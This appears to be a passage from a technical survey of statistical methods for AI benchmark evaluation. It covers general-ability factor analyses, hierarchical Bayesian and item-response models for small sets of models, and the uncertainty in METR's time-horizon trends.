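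His alternative, the structured capabilities model, treats size as an influence on each ability. It also assumes an S-shaped relationship between ability and score, because scores level off near the guessing rate and near 100%. With this model, the large factor split into two, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the explained variance, and another factor accounted for 14%. Kearns concluded that the general factor was an illusion that disappears when a statistical model accounts for size.

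His own results suggest a different explanation. He also fitted a version with the S-shaped relationship but without size, and its three main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. Switching to the S-shaped curve was therefore enough to split the general factor, and adding size barely changed the shares. Size did improve the balance between fit and complexity by two standard criteria, which supports including it in the model but isn't evidence that the general factor consists of size.

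Kearns also removed the part of each subtask's scores that a curve based on model size could predict. The average correlation between subtasks was still 0.48, down from 0.64, so a model that does better than others of its size on one subtask tends to do better on many others.

In another experiment, Kearns left out one subtask at a time and predicted how the highest-scoring fifth of models would do on it. The average squared error was 1.16 with his method's estimates of ability, 1.47 with principal components and 3.56 with model size alone. The ability estimates therefore contain a good deal of useful information beyond size. His method beat principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison had only 19 data points, one per subtask, even though there were thousands of models.

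### Six structures for the same leaderboard

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed how more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard answered individual questions from six benchmarks. They repeatedly sampled questions and fitted six possible structures. They preferred a bifactor model, in which each answer depends on a general factor and a separate factor for its benchmark.

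Four of the six show why they tested predictions as well as fit. The AUC is again calculated on answers left out of the fit, and guessing would give 0.5.

| Structure | RMSEA (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| General factor plus six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| General factor plus six correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

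The most flexible of the four structures fit the data best but made the worst predictions. Even with thousands of models, a good fit can come from a structure's flexibility. When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, flexible structures could still fit well, so the benchmark labels do not fully describe what the questions have in common.

Size mostly affected the general factor. A tenfold increase in parameters raised it by 1.05 units and MMLU-Pro's own factor by 0.52, but changed the other five benchmark factors by no more than 0.13. Some benchmark factors varied with training instead. Models set up to follow instructions in a chat format were 1.82 units higher on the factor for IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 1.03 lower on the one for MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. A general factor alone can't easily explain differences in opposite directions.

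### What larger samples settled

If p tests have an average correlation of r, the largest component accounts for at least (1 + (p − 1)r)/p of the variance. The table compares this minimum with the approximate share expected by chance. The correlation for Haznitrama and colleagues comes from their loadings, and Kearns used rank correlations.

| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Largest component, at least | By chance |
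|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | 58% | 14% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 0.75 | 77% | 16% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 75% | 11% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | 66% | 6% |

All four sets of scores have a dominant component that is far too large to be due to chance. This was already true of the 29 models, so the study that found three factors and the studies that found a general factor disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Burnell and colleagues used a rotation that allows factors to correlate, and their comprehension factor correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling.

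Allowing for related models does not change this conclusion. If the 591 models provided only as much information as 57 independent models, chance would produce a component with about 18% of the variance, far below 75%.

The smaller factors are much less secure. In a parallel analysis of 19 unrelated subtasks and 4,395 independent models, the largest component would capture about 1.14 times as much variance as a single subtask. If the 4,395 models carried only as much information as 200 independent ones, that figure would be roughly 1.7. An analyst who used 1.14 as the cutoff could then mistake the peculiarities of a popular base model for an ability. For example, if hundreds of people submitted fine-tuned versions of a base model that was unusually good at mathematics and poor at history, the two subjects would look like more distinct abilities than they are among models in general. Hardy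 and colleagues warn that families of fine-tuned and merged models can distort a factor analysis in this way.

The studies found different numbers of factors partly because they used different tests. A factor analysis of nine tests drawn from MMLU cannot reveal an ability that MMLU does not require, no matter how many models it includes. The two largest studies used the same leaderboard, so they do not independently confirm each other.

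Restriction of range lowers the correlation between two benchmarks, and it also reduces the share of variance that a general factor explains. Suppose a factor explains 75% of the variance on a typical benchmark. Among models with half the standard deviation in general ability and the same variation in everything else, it would explain 43%. With a quarter of the standard deviation, it would explain 16%. A general factor that explains most of the variance on a leaderboard of small and large models may therefore explain little of the difference between five frontier systems.

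### Ability, size or training data

Everyone in this dispute accepts that scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. They disagree about the cause.

Kearns's best evidence that his largest factor reflects model size is that it was closely related to the number of parameters, although the analysis was not given parameter counts. In the other studies, size had a correlation of 0.70 with Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor and 0.54 with Ilić and Gignac's general factor.

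The case for a general ability depends on how much model size fails to explain. A correlation of 0.54 accounts for only 29% of the variation, and Kearns's subtasks remained moderately correlated after he removed the effect of size. However, the number of parameters is an incomplete measure of scale, because a small model trained on far more text than usual can outperform a larger one. Some of what size fails to explain might therefore reflect differences in training computation.

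If making a model larger generally makes it more able, removing the effect of size also removes part of the ability. The fall from 0.64 to 0.48 shows how much of the shared variation is related to size, but that part could still reflect ability.

Training data could produce a general factor in another way. If some developers use better data on every subject, their models will do better on every test, even if the skills tested are mostly unrelated. Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" instead of intelligence, and say that it may mainly represent achievement, meaning knowledge and skills acquired in training.

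The best evidence for this explanation is indirect. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, a model's contributor accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, compared with 4% for its architecture. They suggest that the differences between contributors come from unrecorded choices such as data mix, amount of computation and fine-tuning methods. This supports a role for training but does not separate the effect of data from that of the other choices.

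Burnell and colleagues found no clear relationship between the amount of training data and any of their factors. But they knew the amount for only 19 models, all trained on between 180 billion and 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For the comprehension factor, the correlation was −0.02, with an interval from −0.47 to 0.44, which does not rule out a substantial effect.

More leaderboard entries are unlikely to resolve the dispute, because size, data and training methods tend to improve together. Experiments that change one of these at a time would be more informative. Ilić and Gignac cite one that compared versions of Google's PaLM 2 with 3.9 to 16.1 billion parameters on 27 benchmarks. Performance generally improved with size, though not at a steady rate on every test. Another experiment could hold size and computation fixed and change only the training data. If better data on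 one subject also improved performance on unrelated subjects, that would be evidence for a general ability. If it improved performance only on tests of that subject, the general factor would seem more likely to result from developers improving many separate skills at once.

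## Bayesian models for small sets of AI systems

Few evaluations include the thousands of models used in the largest factor analyses. For a dozen or so models, statisticians often recommend a hierarchical Bayesian model, which gives related quantities, such as the difficulties of all the items, a common distribution, so that each estimate also draws on data about the others. This works well for 500 items but much less well for four model families, which provide little information to share, so the estimates depend more on the prior.

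### Partial pooling

Return to the example of 12 models and 500 items. A hierarchical Rasch model assumes that the 500 difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ, both unknown. Software fits everything at once, but the calculation amounts to this:

1. Estimate each item's difficulty from its 12 answers, with a standard error e.
2. Estimate μ and τ from all 500 items. The raw estimates vary more than the true difficulties because they include estimation error, so the calculation subtracts the error's share.
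3. Move each estimate towards μ, so that it keeps only the share τ² / (τ² + e²) of its distance from μ.

Statisticians call this partial pooling, because it lies between estimating every item separately and giving all items the same difficulty. If τ is 1 logit, the difficulty estimate for an item that 9 of the 12 models solved, which has a standard error of 0.67, keeps 69% of its distance from μ. If μ is zero, the estimate moves from −1.1 to about −0.8. Pooling hardly changes the estimate of a model's ability, which has a standard error of only 0.10 and would keep 99% of its distance.

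With 500 items, the analyst can estimate τ from the data with a standard error of about 5%, and so does not have to guess how far to move the items.

The same procedure can pull each model towards the average of its family, and each family towards the overall average. This matters when a model has answered few questions. After 20 questions, the standard error of its estimated ability is about 0.5 logits, so if models typically differ from their family's average by 0.5 logits, the procedure moves the estimate about halfway to that average. But it also requires an estimate of the spread between families, which has to be based on the number of families available.

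### An item that every model gets right

For an item that all 12 models solved, only a prior can produce a finite difficulty. To see how much the estimate depends on it, set every model's ability to 0 and give the difficulty b a bell-shaped prior with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The most probable difficulty then satisfies

b = −12s² / (1 + exp(−b))

The solution is about −1.8 logits if s is 1 and −2.8 if s is 2. The table shows how much the choice of prior matters for other items.

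| Models correct, out of 12 | Maximum likelihood | Prior with standard deviation 1 | Prior with standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | −1.1 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| 11 | −2.4 | −1.4 | −2.0 |
| 12 | none | −1.8 | −2.8 |

For the item that nine models solved, the estimates under the two priors differ by 0.2 logits, well within the standard error. For the item that all 12 solved, they differ by a full logit. A model of average ability would fail this item 15% of the time under the first prior and 6% under the second. The 95% credible interval runs from −3.2 to −0.7 under the first prior and from −5.6 to −1.2 under the second. The estimate also depends on how the posterior is summarized, since the mean of the second posterior is −3.1, not the −2.8 used here.

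A hierarchical model improves on this by estimating s from the other items. It still assumes that the difficulties follow a bell curve, and items that every system solves provide almost no evidence about the curve's shape at the easy end. If a benchmark contains many trivial questions, the model will overestimate their difficulty. This is a minor problem if there are only a few such items, but a serious one if they make up a quarter of the benchmark.

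### Fixed models and random items

Human testing usually treats people as random draws from a population and each item as a fixed object with its own parameters. That suits an exam with 2,000 candidates and 50 items. De Boeck (2008) argued in *Random Item IRT Models* that treating items as random also makes sense in theory and is promising in practice for measuring people and explaining why some items are harder than others.

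AI benchmarks have few models and many items, so it is natural to treat the models as fixed and the items as random. For each item, the analyst calculates the probability of the observed pattern of 12 answers at every possible difficulty and averages these probabilities over the bell curve of difficulties. The estimates are the abilities and the curve that together make all 500 patterns most probable. This leaves 13 unknowns (12 abilities, plus the curve's mean and spread, minus one for the arbitrary zero point), compared with 511 if every item has its own difficulty.

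Items that all the models solved can stay in the data because no item needs its own estimate. Maximum likelihood with a separate difficulty for every item exaggerates the gaps between abilities, by a factor of roughly 12/11 for 12 models, and adding items does not remove this bias. The method here avoids it. It also makes no assumption about how abilities are distributed; such an assumption caused trouble in the simulations by Jiang and colleagues. However, because the method treats the models as fixed, the analyst can draw conclusions only about these 12.

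### Discriminations from a small sample

Partial pooling is particularly useful for the 2PL model, where separate estimates of discrimination are often less accurate than the Rasch assumption that all items discriminate equally. In the earlier example, the true discriminations have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the analyst knows that figure, the typical errors are as follows.

| Test-takers | All equal (Rasch) | Estimated separately (2PL) | Partially pooled |
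|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 500 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The pooled estimates are the best in every row, so an analyst no longer has to choose between the two IRT models. They improve on the Rasch model by 20% with 100 test-takers but by almost nothing with 12, where the pooled model is effectively a Rasch model.

The analyst also has to estimate the standard deviation of 0.2 for the true discriminations. With 12 models and 500 items, the estimated variance would be 0.04 with a standard error of about 0.04, so the analyst could not distinguish this amount of variation from none. More items would help if the estimation errors are independent between items, but they may not be, because the same 12 models produce all of them.

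### HiBayES

The best-known framework of this kind in AI evaluation comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to get stable estimates even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Such a method is needed when there are few questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the usual standard error formulas are adequate for benchmarks with thousands of questions but not for small specialised ones.

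The HiBayES examples have many answers from very few models. The first tests one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The model's estimated success rates are 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). A plain average over all the questions would mostly reflect reasoning, which has five times as many questions as coding. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance, however, lies midway between the two success rates.

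The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. Conventional tests and the Bayesian model agree that GPT-4o is better on two of them, DS-1000 (coding) and BoolQ (reading questions). The third example uses 11,650 answers from four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that more reasoning effort improves performance. The effect was positive at all three levels of difficulty for o3-mini, but only on easy and medium tasks for o1. They ran the other two models without reasoning, so the evidence about effort comes from two models by the same developer, OpenAI. The data are enough to describe o1 and o3-mini, but they only weakly support a general claim about reasoning models, whatever prior is used.

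Luettgau and colleagues also propose concluding that two models perform equally well when the narrower credible interval lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule is unsafe with little data, because one interval may be wide enough to contain the other even if the models are very different. It is better to calculate the posterior distribution of the difference in performance, and then the probability that this difference is smaller than some margin that matters in practice.

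The posterior distribution of the difference also gives the probability that one model is better than another. If two models score 70% and 73% on separate sets of 500 comparable questions, and the prior favours neither, there is about an 85% probability that the second is better. This calculation needs only two models, and most readers will find the result easier to use than a p-value.

A later comparison, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, tested HiBayES against simple confidence intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. HiBayES's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those of a cluster bootstrap. A prior produces some of this stability automatically because it stays the same when the data change, so an estimate can be very stable because the data have little influence on it.

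### Three or four families

A hierarchical model estimates the spread between groups poorly when there are few groups. Suppose an analyst knows the average ability of each family of AI systems exactly and wants to estimate the standard deviation in the wider population of families. With four families, the 95% interval runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times the observed standard deviation, and with three it runs from 0.52 to 6.3 times. With 500 families, it would run from 0.94 to 1.07 times. Testing the systems on more questions would not narrow the intervals for three or four families, because the averages are already known exactly.

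A Bayesian analysis combines this very weak evidence with a prior for the spread. The next table shows this for three priors, assuming an observed standard deviation of 1 logit between family averages. The half-normal prior is the positive half of a bell curve. The half-t prior has a longer tail, so it gives large values more probability.

| Prior for the spread between families | Estimate from 4 families | 95% interval | Estimate from 31 families |
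|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 to 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Half-t, scale 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 to 3.6 | 1.0 |

With four families, the prior largely determines both the estimate and the width of the interval. Under the first prior, a fifth family two logits above the average would be practically impossible, while under the third it would not be very surprising. With 31 families, the two wider priors give similar results, but the narrowest one still distorts the result.

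All three priors are realistic choices. The HiBayES examples use half-normal priors with scales from 0.1 to 1. In the comparison of two models on four benchmarks, the scale is 0.1 at every level, including the spread between models. This prior puts 95% probability on a spread below 0.2 logits. The single-model example uses the same prior for the spread between coding and reasoning, which differed by 1.8 logits. The prior has little effect on the estimates for coding and reasoning, because each has more than a thousand answers, but it greatly reduces the estimated spread. By a rough calculation, it keeps that estimate near 0.35 logits, although the sample standard deviation of the two values is 1.3. A forecast for a third kind of task would therefore be far too confident.

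*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the HiBayES priors as non-informative. That may be fair for the success rates, but the prior for the spread is highly informative.

Real data on agents show the same weakness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) fitted a hierarchical model to 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 scaffolds at 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks. It used the half-t prior in the last row of the table. The estimated standard deviation between models was 0.78 logits, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 1.07. Between scaffolds it was 0.79, but the interval ran from 0.06 to 1.74. The choice of scaffold might therefore make almost no difference on average, or more difference than the choice of model.

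Thirteen scaffolds should give a somewhat narrower interval than that. But 11 of the 13 were used on a single benchmark, which makes it hard to tell whether a high score comes from a good scaffold or an easy benchmark. Hardy and colleagues warn that a prior can produce an estimate for a comparison that the data barely support, but it cannot replace data that link the things being compared.

They also calculated how much more tasks would help. Reliability here means the share of the variation in measured performance that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. For fixed pairs of model and scaffold, it was between 0.94 and 0.99 on every benchmark. For the underlying models it was between 0.15 and 0.84, because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds and some models did better in one than in another. With unlimited tasks, a benchmark's reliability for ranking models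 could rise no higher than

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA / n)

where σ²_M is the variance between models, σ²_MA the variance in how well particular models suit particular scaffolds, and n the number of scaffolds. The improvement was at most 0.10 on any benchmark. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, infinitely many tasks would raise reliability from 0.148 to 0.153. A third or fourth scaffold would do more, and would also give the prior less to decide.

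### Repeated runs on AIME 2025 and Toolathlon

Hierarchical models are more reliable for repeated runs, because every pair of model and task provides information about how runs vary. Agents tend to be consistent on any one task. On GAIA, Luettgau and colleagues found that models usually either passed all of their attempts at a task or failed all of them. The ordinary binomial formula therefore overstates how much information ten attempts provide, because it treats them as independent observations whose chance of success depends only on the model's ability and the task's difficulty.

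The remedy is a beta-binomial distribution, which gives each pair of model and task its own chance of success, scattered around the value that the formula predicts. A concentration parameter κ controls the scatter. The number of independent runs that n actual runs are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)/(κ + 1))

This is the same formula as for related models, with runs in place of family members. If κ is 9, ten runs give about as much information as five independent runs.

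*Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) added this distribution to a hierarchical Rasch model and applied it to AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. The new model fitted both benchmarks much better than the binomial version. The rankings hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but the standard approaches had substantially underestimated the uncertainty. The new model therefore mainly affects claims that one agent is better than another.

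*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known security flaws in software, reached the same conclusion with a similar model. It compared statistical models by the log probability they gave to answers left out of the fit. The beta-binomial version of the Rasch model scored 155 higher than the binomial version, with a standard error of 21. The 2PL version, which lets the flaws differ in discrimination, brought no improvement, scoring 5.6 lower with a standard error of 6.3.

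### Placing a new model among six others

A different approach avoids the population of models altogether. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, chose six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1, as anchors and asked where a new model ranks among them. The anchors divide the scale into seven intervals, counting those below the weakest and above the strongest. The method has four steps:

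1. Run each anchor ten times on each of 50 questions and record its success rate on every question.
2. Give each interval a prior probability in proportion to the gap between the overall success rates of the anchors on either side.
3. Assume that a model in a given interval solves each question with a probability halfway between the success rates of those two anchors.
4. Run the new model, multiply the probabilities of its answers for each interval, and combine them with the prior.

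The anchors' overall success rates ranged from 14% to 82%. With all 50 questions, the method placed DeepSeek-R1 between o3-mini-high and o1. With 20 questions, the most likely interval for each of four other test models still had a probability of at least 65%. With ten or fewer questions, no interval for DeepSeek-R1 reached a probability of 50%.

Xiao and colleagues object that item response theory (IRT) usually assumes abilities follow a bell-shaped distribution, which is doubtful for a small number of language models. The objection is reasonable. Their own question, whether a given model is better than GPT-4o, suits a small set because it compares two particular models, so it doesn't matter how typical they are.

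But the stated probabilities depend on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. Suppose the two weakest anchors failed a question in all ten runs, the two strongest solved it every time, and the new model solves it. Xiao and colleagues replace success rates of 0% and 100% with 1% and 99%, so this one answer multiplies by 99 the odds that the new model falls between the two strongest anchors rather than the two weakest. Adding one success and one failure to each anchor's record, a common alternative, would multiply those odds by 11. After two such questions, the factors are 9,801 and 121.

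The third step is also a strong assumption. A model with o1's overall ability may be much better than o1 at chemistry and worse at logic puzzles, and the method will treat each of these differences as evidence about rank. More questions make the probabilities sharper whether or not the assumption holds. Repeating each question ten times makes the overconfidence worse, because the calculation treats the runs as independent, which the results from GAIA and Toolathlon contradict.

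### Credible intervals for a neural IRT model

*Laplace-PSN-IRT*, from July 2026, uses a Laplace approximation to calculate credible intervals for the neural estimator of Zhou and colleagues. The approximation is a bell curve centered on the best-fitting values. The faster the fit gets worse away from those values, the narrower the curve and the interval. To keep the calculation manageable, the paper applies the approximation only to the last layer of each network.

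The paper then checked the predicted chances of success against held-out answers. When only the abilities were uncertain, the predictions were off by 5 to 7 percentage points on average. When both difficulty and discrimination were uncertain, they were off by 18 to 26 points, and ten times as much data did not help. The paper therefore fixed discrimination, guessing rate and ceiling and let only difficulty vary, which reduced the error to 8 points. As a result, the published item intervals leave out the uncertainty about three of each item's four properties.

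Averaging over uncertain item difficulties improved the choice of items. For a 400-item short test, it raised Kendall's tau between the short test's ranking and the full test's ranking from 0.55 to 0.86, about the same as with randomly chosen items.

Only 2 of the 66 pairs of models had a clear winner, with a probability above 95%. This is hard to reconcile with the data. Each model answered about 29,000 items, so a score has a standard error below 0.3 percentage points, and a gap of two points would settle the order of two models on questions of this kind. The intervals for ability therefore seem far too wide, more likely because of the approximation than because of any real doubt about the order. The check on predicted answers would not necessarily reveal this, because it doesn't test the width of those intervals.

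### Predicting difficulty from the text of a question

An analyst can pull each item's estimated difficulty towards the value that its wording suggests, instead of pulling every item towards the same average. Psychometricians call information used in this way, such as an item's wording, a covariate. *Bayesian Item Response Modeling in R with brms and Stan* (2019), a tutorial for a widely used software package, shows how to include covariates for items or for test-takers, such as a person's age.

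Truong and colleagues predict a question's difficulty from its text alone. Their method converts each question and its context into a list of numbers, which a predictor uses to estimate the difficulty. They put this estimate into the Rasch formula and adjust the predictor to make the observed answers as probable as possible. A single predictor covers all 22 datasets, which contain more than 217,000 questions, and it can estimate the difficulty of a new question before any model has answered it. They report that this works about as well as ordinary calibration and takes far fewer resources. They also trained a language model to write new questions of a requested difficulty.

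Predicting an item's difficulty from its text can add as much information as testing several more models. When three quarters of models solve an item, each model's answer provides 0.19 units of information about the item's difficulty. A normal prior shared by all items, with a standard deviation of 1 logit, provides 1 unit, as much as about five models. If the text explained half of the variation in difficulty, the prediction would provide 2 units, as much as about 11 models. Combined with real answers from 12 models, it would reduce the standard error from 0.67 logits with the answers alone to 0.49.

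That is a substantial gain, but the information comes from the 172 earlier models whose answers trained the predictor. If a type of question was hard for those models but is easy for new ones, the predictor will still rate it as hard based on its wording, and a small set of new models will not provide enough answers to correct the prediction.

### Checking how much the prior decides

The simplest check is to repeat the analysis with other priors. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' method does this with a set of plausible priors and reports the range of posterior distributions. For the item that all 12 models solved, prior standard deviations from 1 to 2 would give difficulties from −2.8 to −1.8. Reporting that range is more informative than reporting either value alone.

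In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) tried several priors in a model that groups similar prompts, and their results changed only under particularly strong ones. They had data on many prompts. With only four model families, the estimated spread between families would usually change with the prior, in which case the analyst can report the range of estimates across priors or drop the claim.

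Simulations used to plan a sample size can also show whether the intervals have the right width. An analyst invents 12 models in four families and counts how often the 95% intervals contain the true values. The invented models should depart from the formula in realistic ways, for example by sharing a weakness within a family. Otherwise the method will have the same advantage as the 2PL model in Kang's simulations. Luettgau and colleagues recommend a related step, the prior predictive check, in which the analyst generates results from the prior alone and judges whether they look plausible. For example, a spread prior with a scale of 0.1 would almost never generate two domains 1.8 logits apart.

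Predicting data left out of the fit is the most demanding check, but how demanding it is depends on what the analyst leaves out. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* left out single answers, so every prediction was for a model and an item that the networks had already seen. Llewellyn and colleagues gave each of their five test sets a similar mix of prompt groups to the full dataset. Such tests provide little evidence about a model from a new developer.

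Hardy and colleagues also compared their hierarchical estimates with four outside benchmarks. Kendall's tau averaged 0.79 for these estimates and 0.46 for a plain average of scores. Each comparison used only 6 to 20 models, and all four bootstrap intervals for the difference included zero, so the advantage is likely but unproven.

For a claim about new models, the analyst should leave out one whole family at a time and predict its results from the others. Four families allow only four such trials. If the supposed 95% intervals really covered a new family only 70% of the time, they would still cover all four held-out families 24% of the time.

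## Fitting a trend through a few frontier models

Many predictions about future AI models extend a line fitted to the results of past ones. The best-known line comes from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, and shows how long a task AI agents can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The paper also suggested that growth might have sped up since 2024, but *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on a later update, points out that only six data points supported this.

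### How METR estimates a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks against the clock and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs each AI model on every task several times. If h is the model's horizon, its chance of success on a task of length t is

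P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

This is the 2PL formula with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty, except that each AI model, rather than each task, has its own slope β. In a March note on its methods, METR (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks in 80 families of similar tasks. METR fits the curve separately for each AI model and gives less weight to each task in a large family.

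METR bases task difficulty on how long people take, so it does not have to calibrate 230 tasks on a dozen AI models. But these times are noisy: by the note's estimate, 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses fall within a factor of four. The longest tasks depend mostly on expert guesses. In version 1.1 of the suite, released in January 2026, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured times (METR, 2026).

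The time horizon estimated for a single model is imprecise. Version 1.1 of METR's estimates put Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 3 hours to over 12. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which failed few of the available tasks, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

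### What the published intervals cover

The first version of the data had 33 AI models, including 17 that set a record on release. Version 1.1 has 14 models, including 11 that set a record. METR usually fits its trend only to the record-setters. The table gives the doubling times in days, with 95% intervals where METR published them.

| Models released | First version | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
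| Since 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 196, using old estimates for models from before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The intervals come from a bootstrap that redraws task families, tasks and runs but keeps the same AI models. An interval of 107 to 161 days therefore accounts for the possibility of using other tasks of the same kind, but not for the possibility of developers releasing somewhat better or worse models. The growth rates since 2024, which are the fastest, have no interval.

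*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software industry, fits METR's trend to 10,000 resampled sets of models. It acknowledges that its bands leave out uncertainty about the tasks. A full interval would require resampling both the models and the tasks.

METR's latest version appeared on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. This doubling time, about 110 days, is just inside the January interval for growth since 2023.

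### Twelve models over three years or five over one

Suppose that the horizon grows by 3 doublings a year, and that individual models typically lie half a doubling above or below the line. If n models are evenly spread over T years and the scatter is σ doublings, the standard error of the estimated growth rate is

(σ / T) × √( 12(n − 1) / (n(n + 1)) )

Quadrupling the number of models roughly halves the standard error of the fitted slope, as does doubling the period the models span. The 95% t interval extends 2.23 standard errors on either side of the estimate with 12 models and 3.18 with five.

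| Models | Period | 95% interval, doublings a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 years | 2.7 to 3.3 | 3.6 to 4.5 months |
| 5 | 3 years | 2.3 to 3.7 | 3.3 to 5.2 months |
| 12 | 1 year | 2.0 to 4.0 | 3.0 to 6.1 months |
| 5 | 1 year | 1.0 to 5.0 | 2.4 to 12 months |

More tasks would help less than more models or a longer period. If errors from the choice of tasks caused half the variance of the scatter, an unlimited number of tasks would still leave the last interval at 1.6 to 4.4. The remaining scatter comes from real differences between models, which no test can remove.

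Real data give a similar result. In version 1.1, the models that set records in 2025 were Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes), o3 (121), GPT-5 (214) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320), released between February and November. A line fitted to these four points rises by 3.0 doublings a year, with an interval from about 0.5 to 5.5.

The choice of tasks still matters for the longer trend. METR's interval for growth since 2023 corresponds to 2.3 to 3.4 doublings a year. That interval reflects only the choice of tasks and runs, yet it is wider than the range in the first row of the table. Changing the task suite also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, although the two versions used somewhat different sets of models.

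The two shortages are worst together, because the newest model has the most influence on a short trend and usually the least certain horizon. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were 66 hours instead of 12, it would be 2.5 doublings higher. That difference would raise the estimated growth rate by 2 doublings a year if Opus 4.6 were the last of five models in a year, but by only 0.35 if it were the last of 12 models in three years.

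### Successive releases and record-setters

These calculations treat each model's distance from the line as independent of the others. But successive models from one developer are related, so an unusually good one is often followed by another. If the distances of neighbouring releases have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step, the usual formula understates the standard error by about a third for five models and 40% for 12. This happens because related points provide less separate evidence than the formula assumes, and because their similarity makes the estimated scatter too small.

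Record-setting models, like leaderboard winners, tend to score high partly by luck, and luck plays a larger part when more models compete. If five equally good models come out together and each estimate has an error of half a doubling, the highest estimate will be too high by about 0.6 doublings on average. When a trend uses only record-setters, a growing number of releases can therefore look like faster progress. METR also skips some models, and its page listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among those without a time horizon.

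### One scale for many benchmarks

Combining benchmarks can also extend a trend over a longer period, since most benchmarks become too easy after a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) uses an incomplete table of scores to place AI models and benchmarks on one scale. It essentially applies the 2PL formula to whole benchmarks instead of single items, to predict a model's score on each benchmark. Two models that were not tested on any of the same benchmarks can still be compared if other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

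The calculation doesn't use release dates, yet the estimated abilities rose in a straight line over time. Epoch AI, where Ho and colleagues developed the method, publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that relies on the index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores all other models relative to these two. Using different anchor models or scores would change the number of points gained per year but not the ratio between two periods' growth rates.

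When a scale combines old and new benchmarks, the few models tested on both determine how its two parts fit together, because new, hard benchmarks have results mainly from new models and old benchmarks mainly from old ones. Suppose that a model's ability typically differs by 3 points between the old and new benchmarks, and five models have taken both. The alignment between the two parts then has a standard error of 3/√5, or 1.3 points. Every newer model's score shares this error, so testing more new models on the new benchmarks alone would not reduce it. METR's scale avoids this problem because it compares easy and hard tasks by how long they take people, but it needs a measured or estimated time for every task.

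### Disputes about the scale

Critics have questioned whether the time a task takes a human measures its difficulty for an AI model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI models. Difficulty rose steadily with human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

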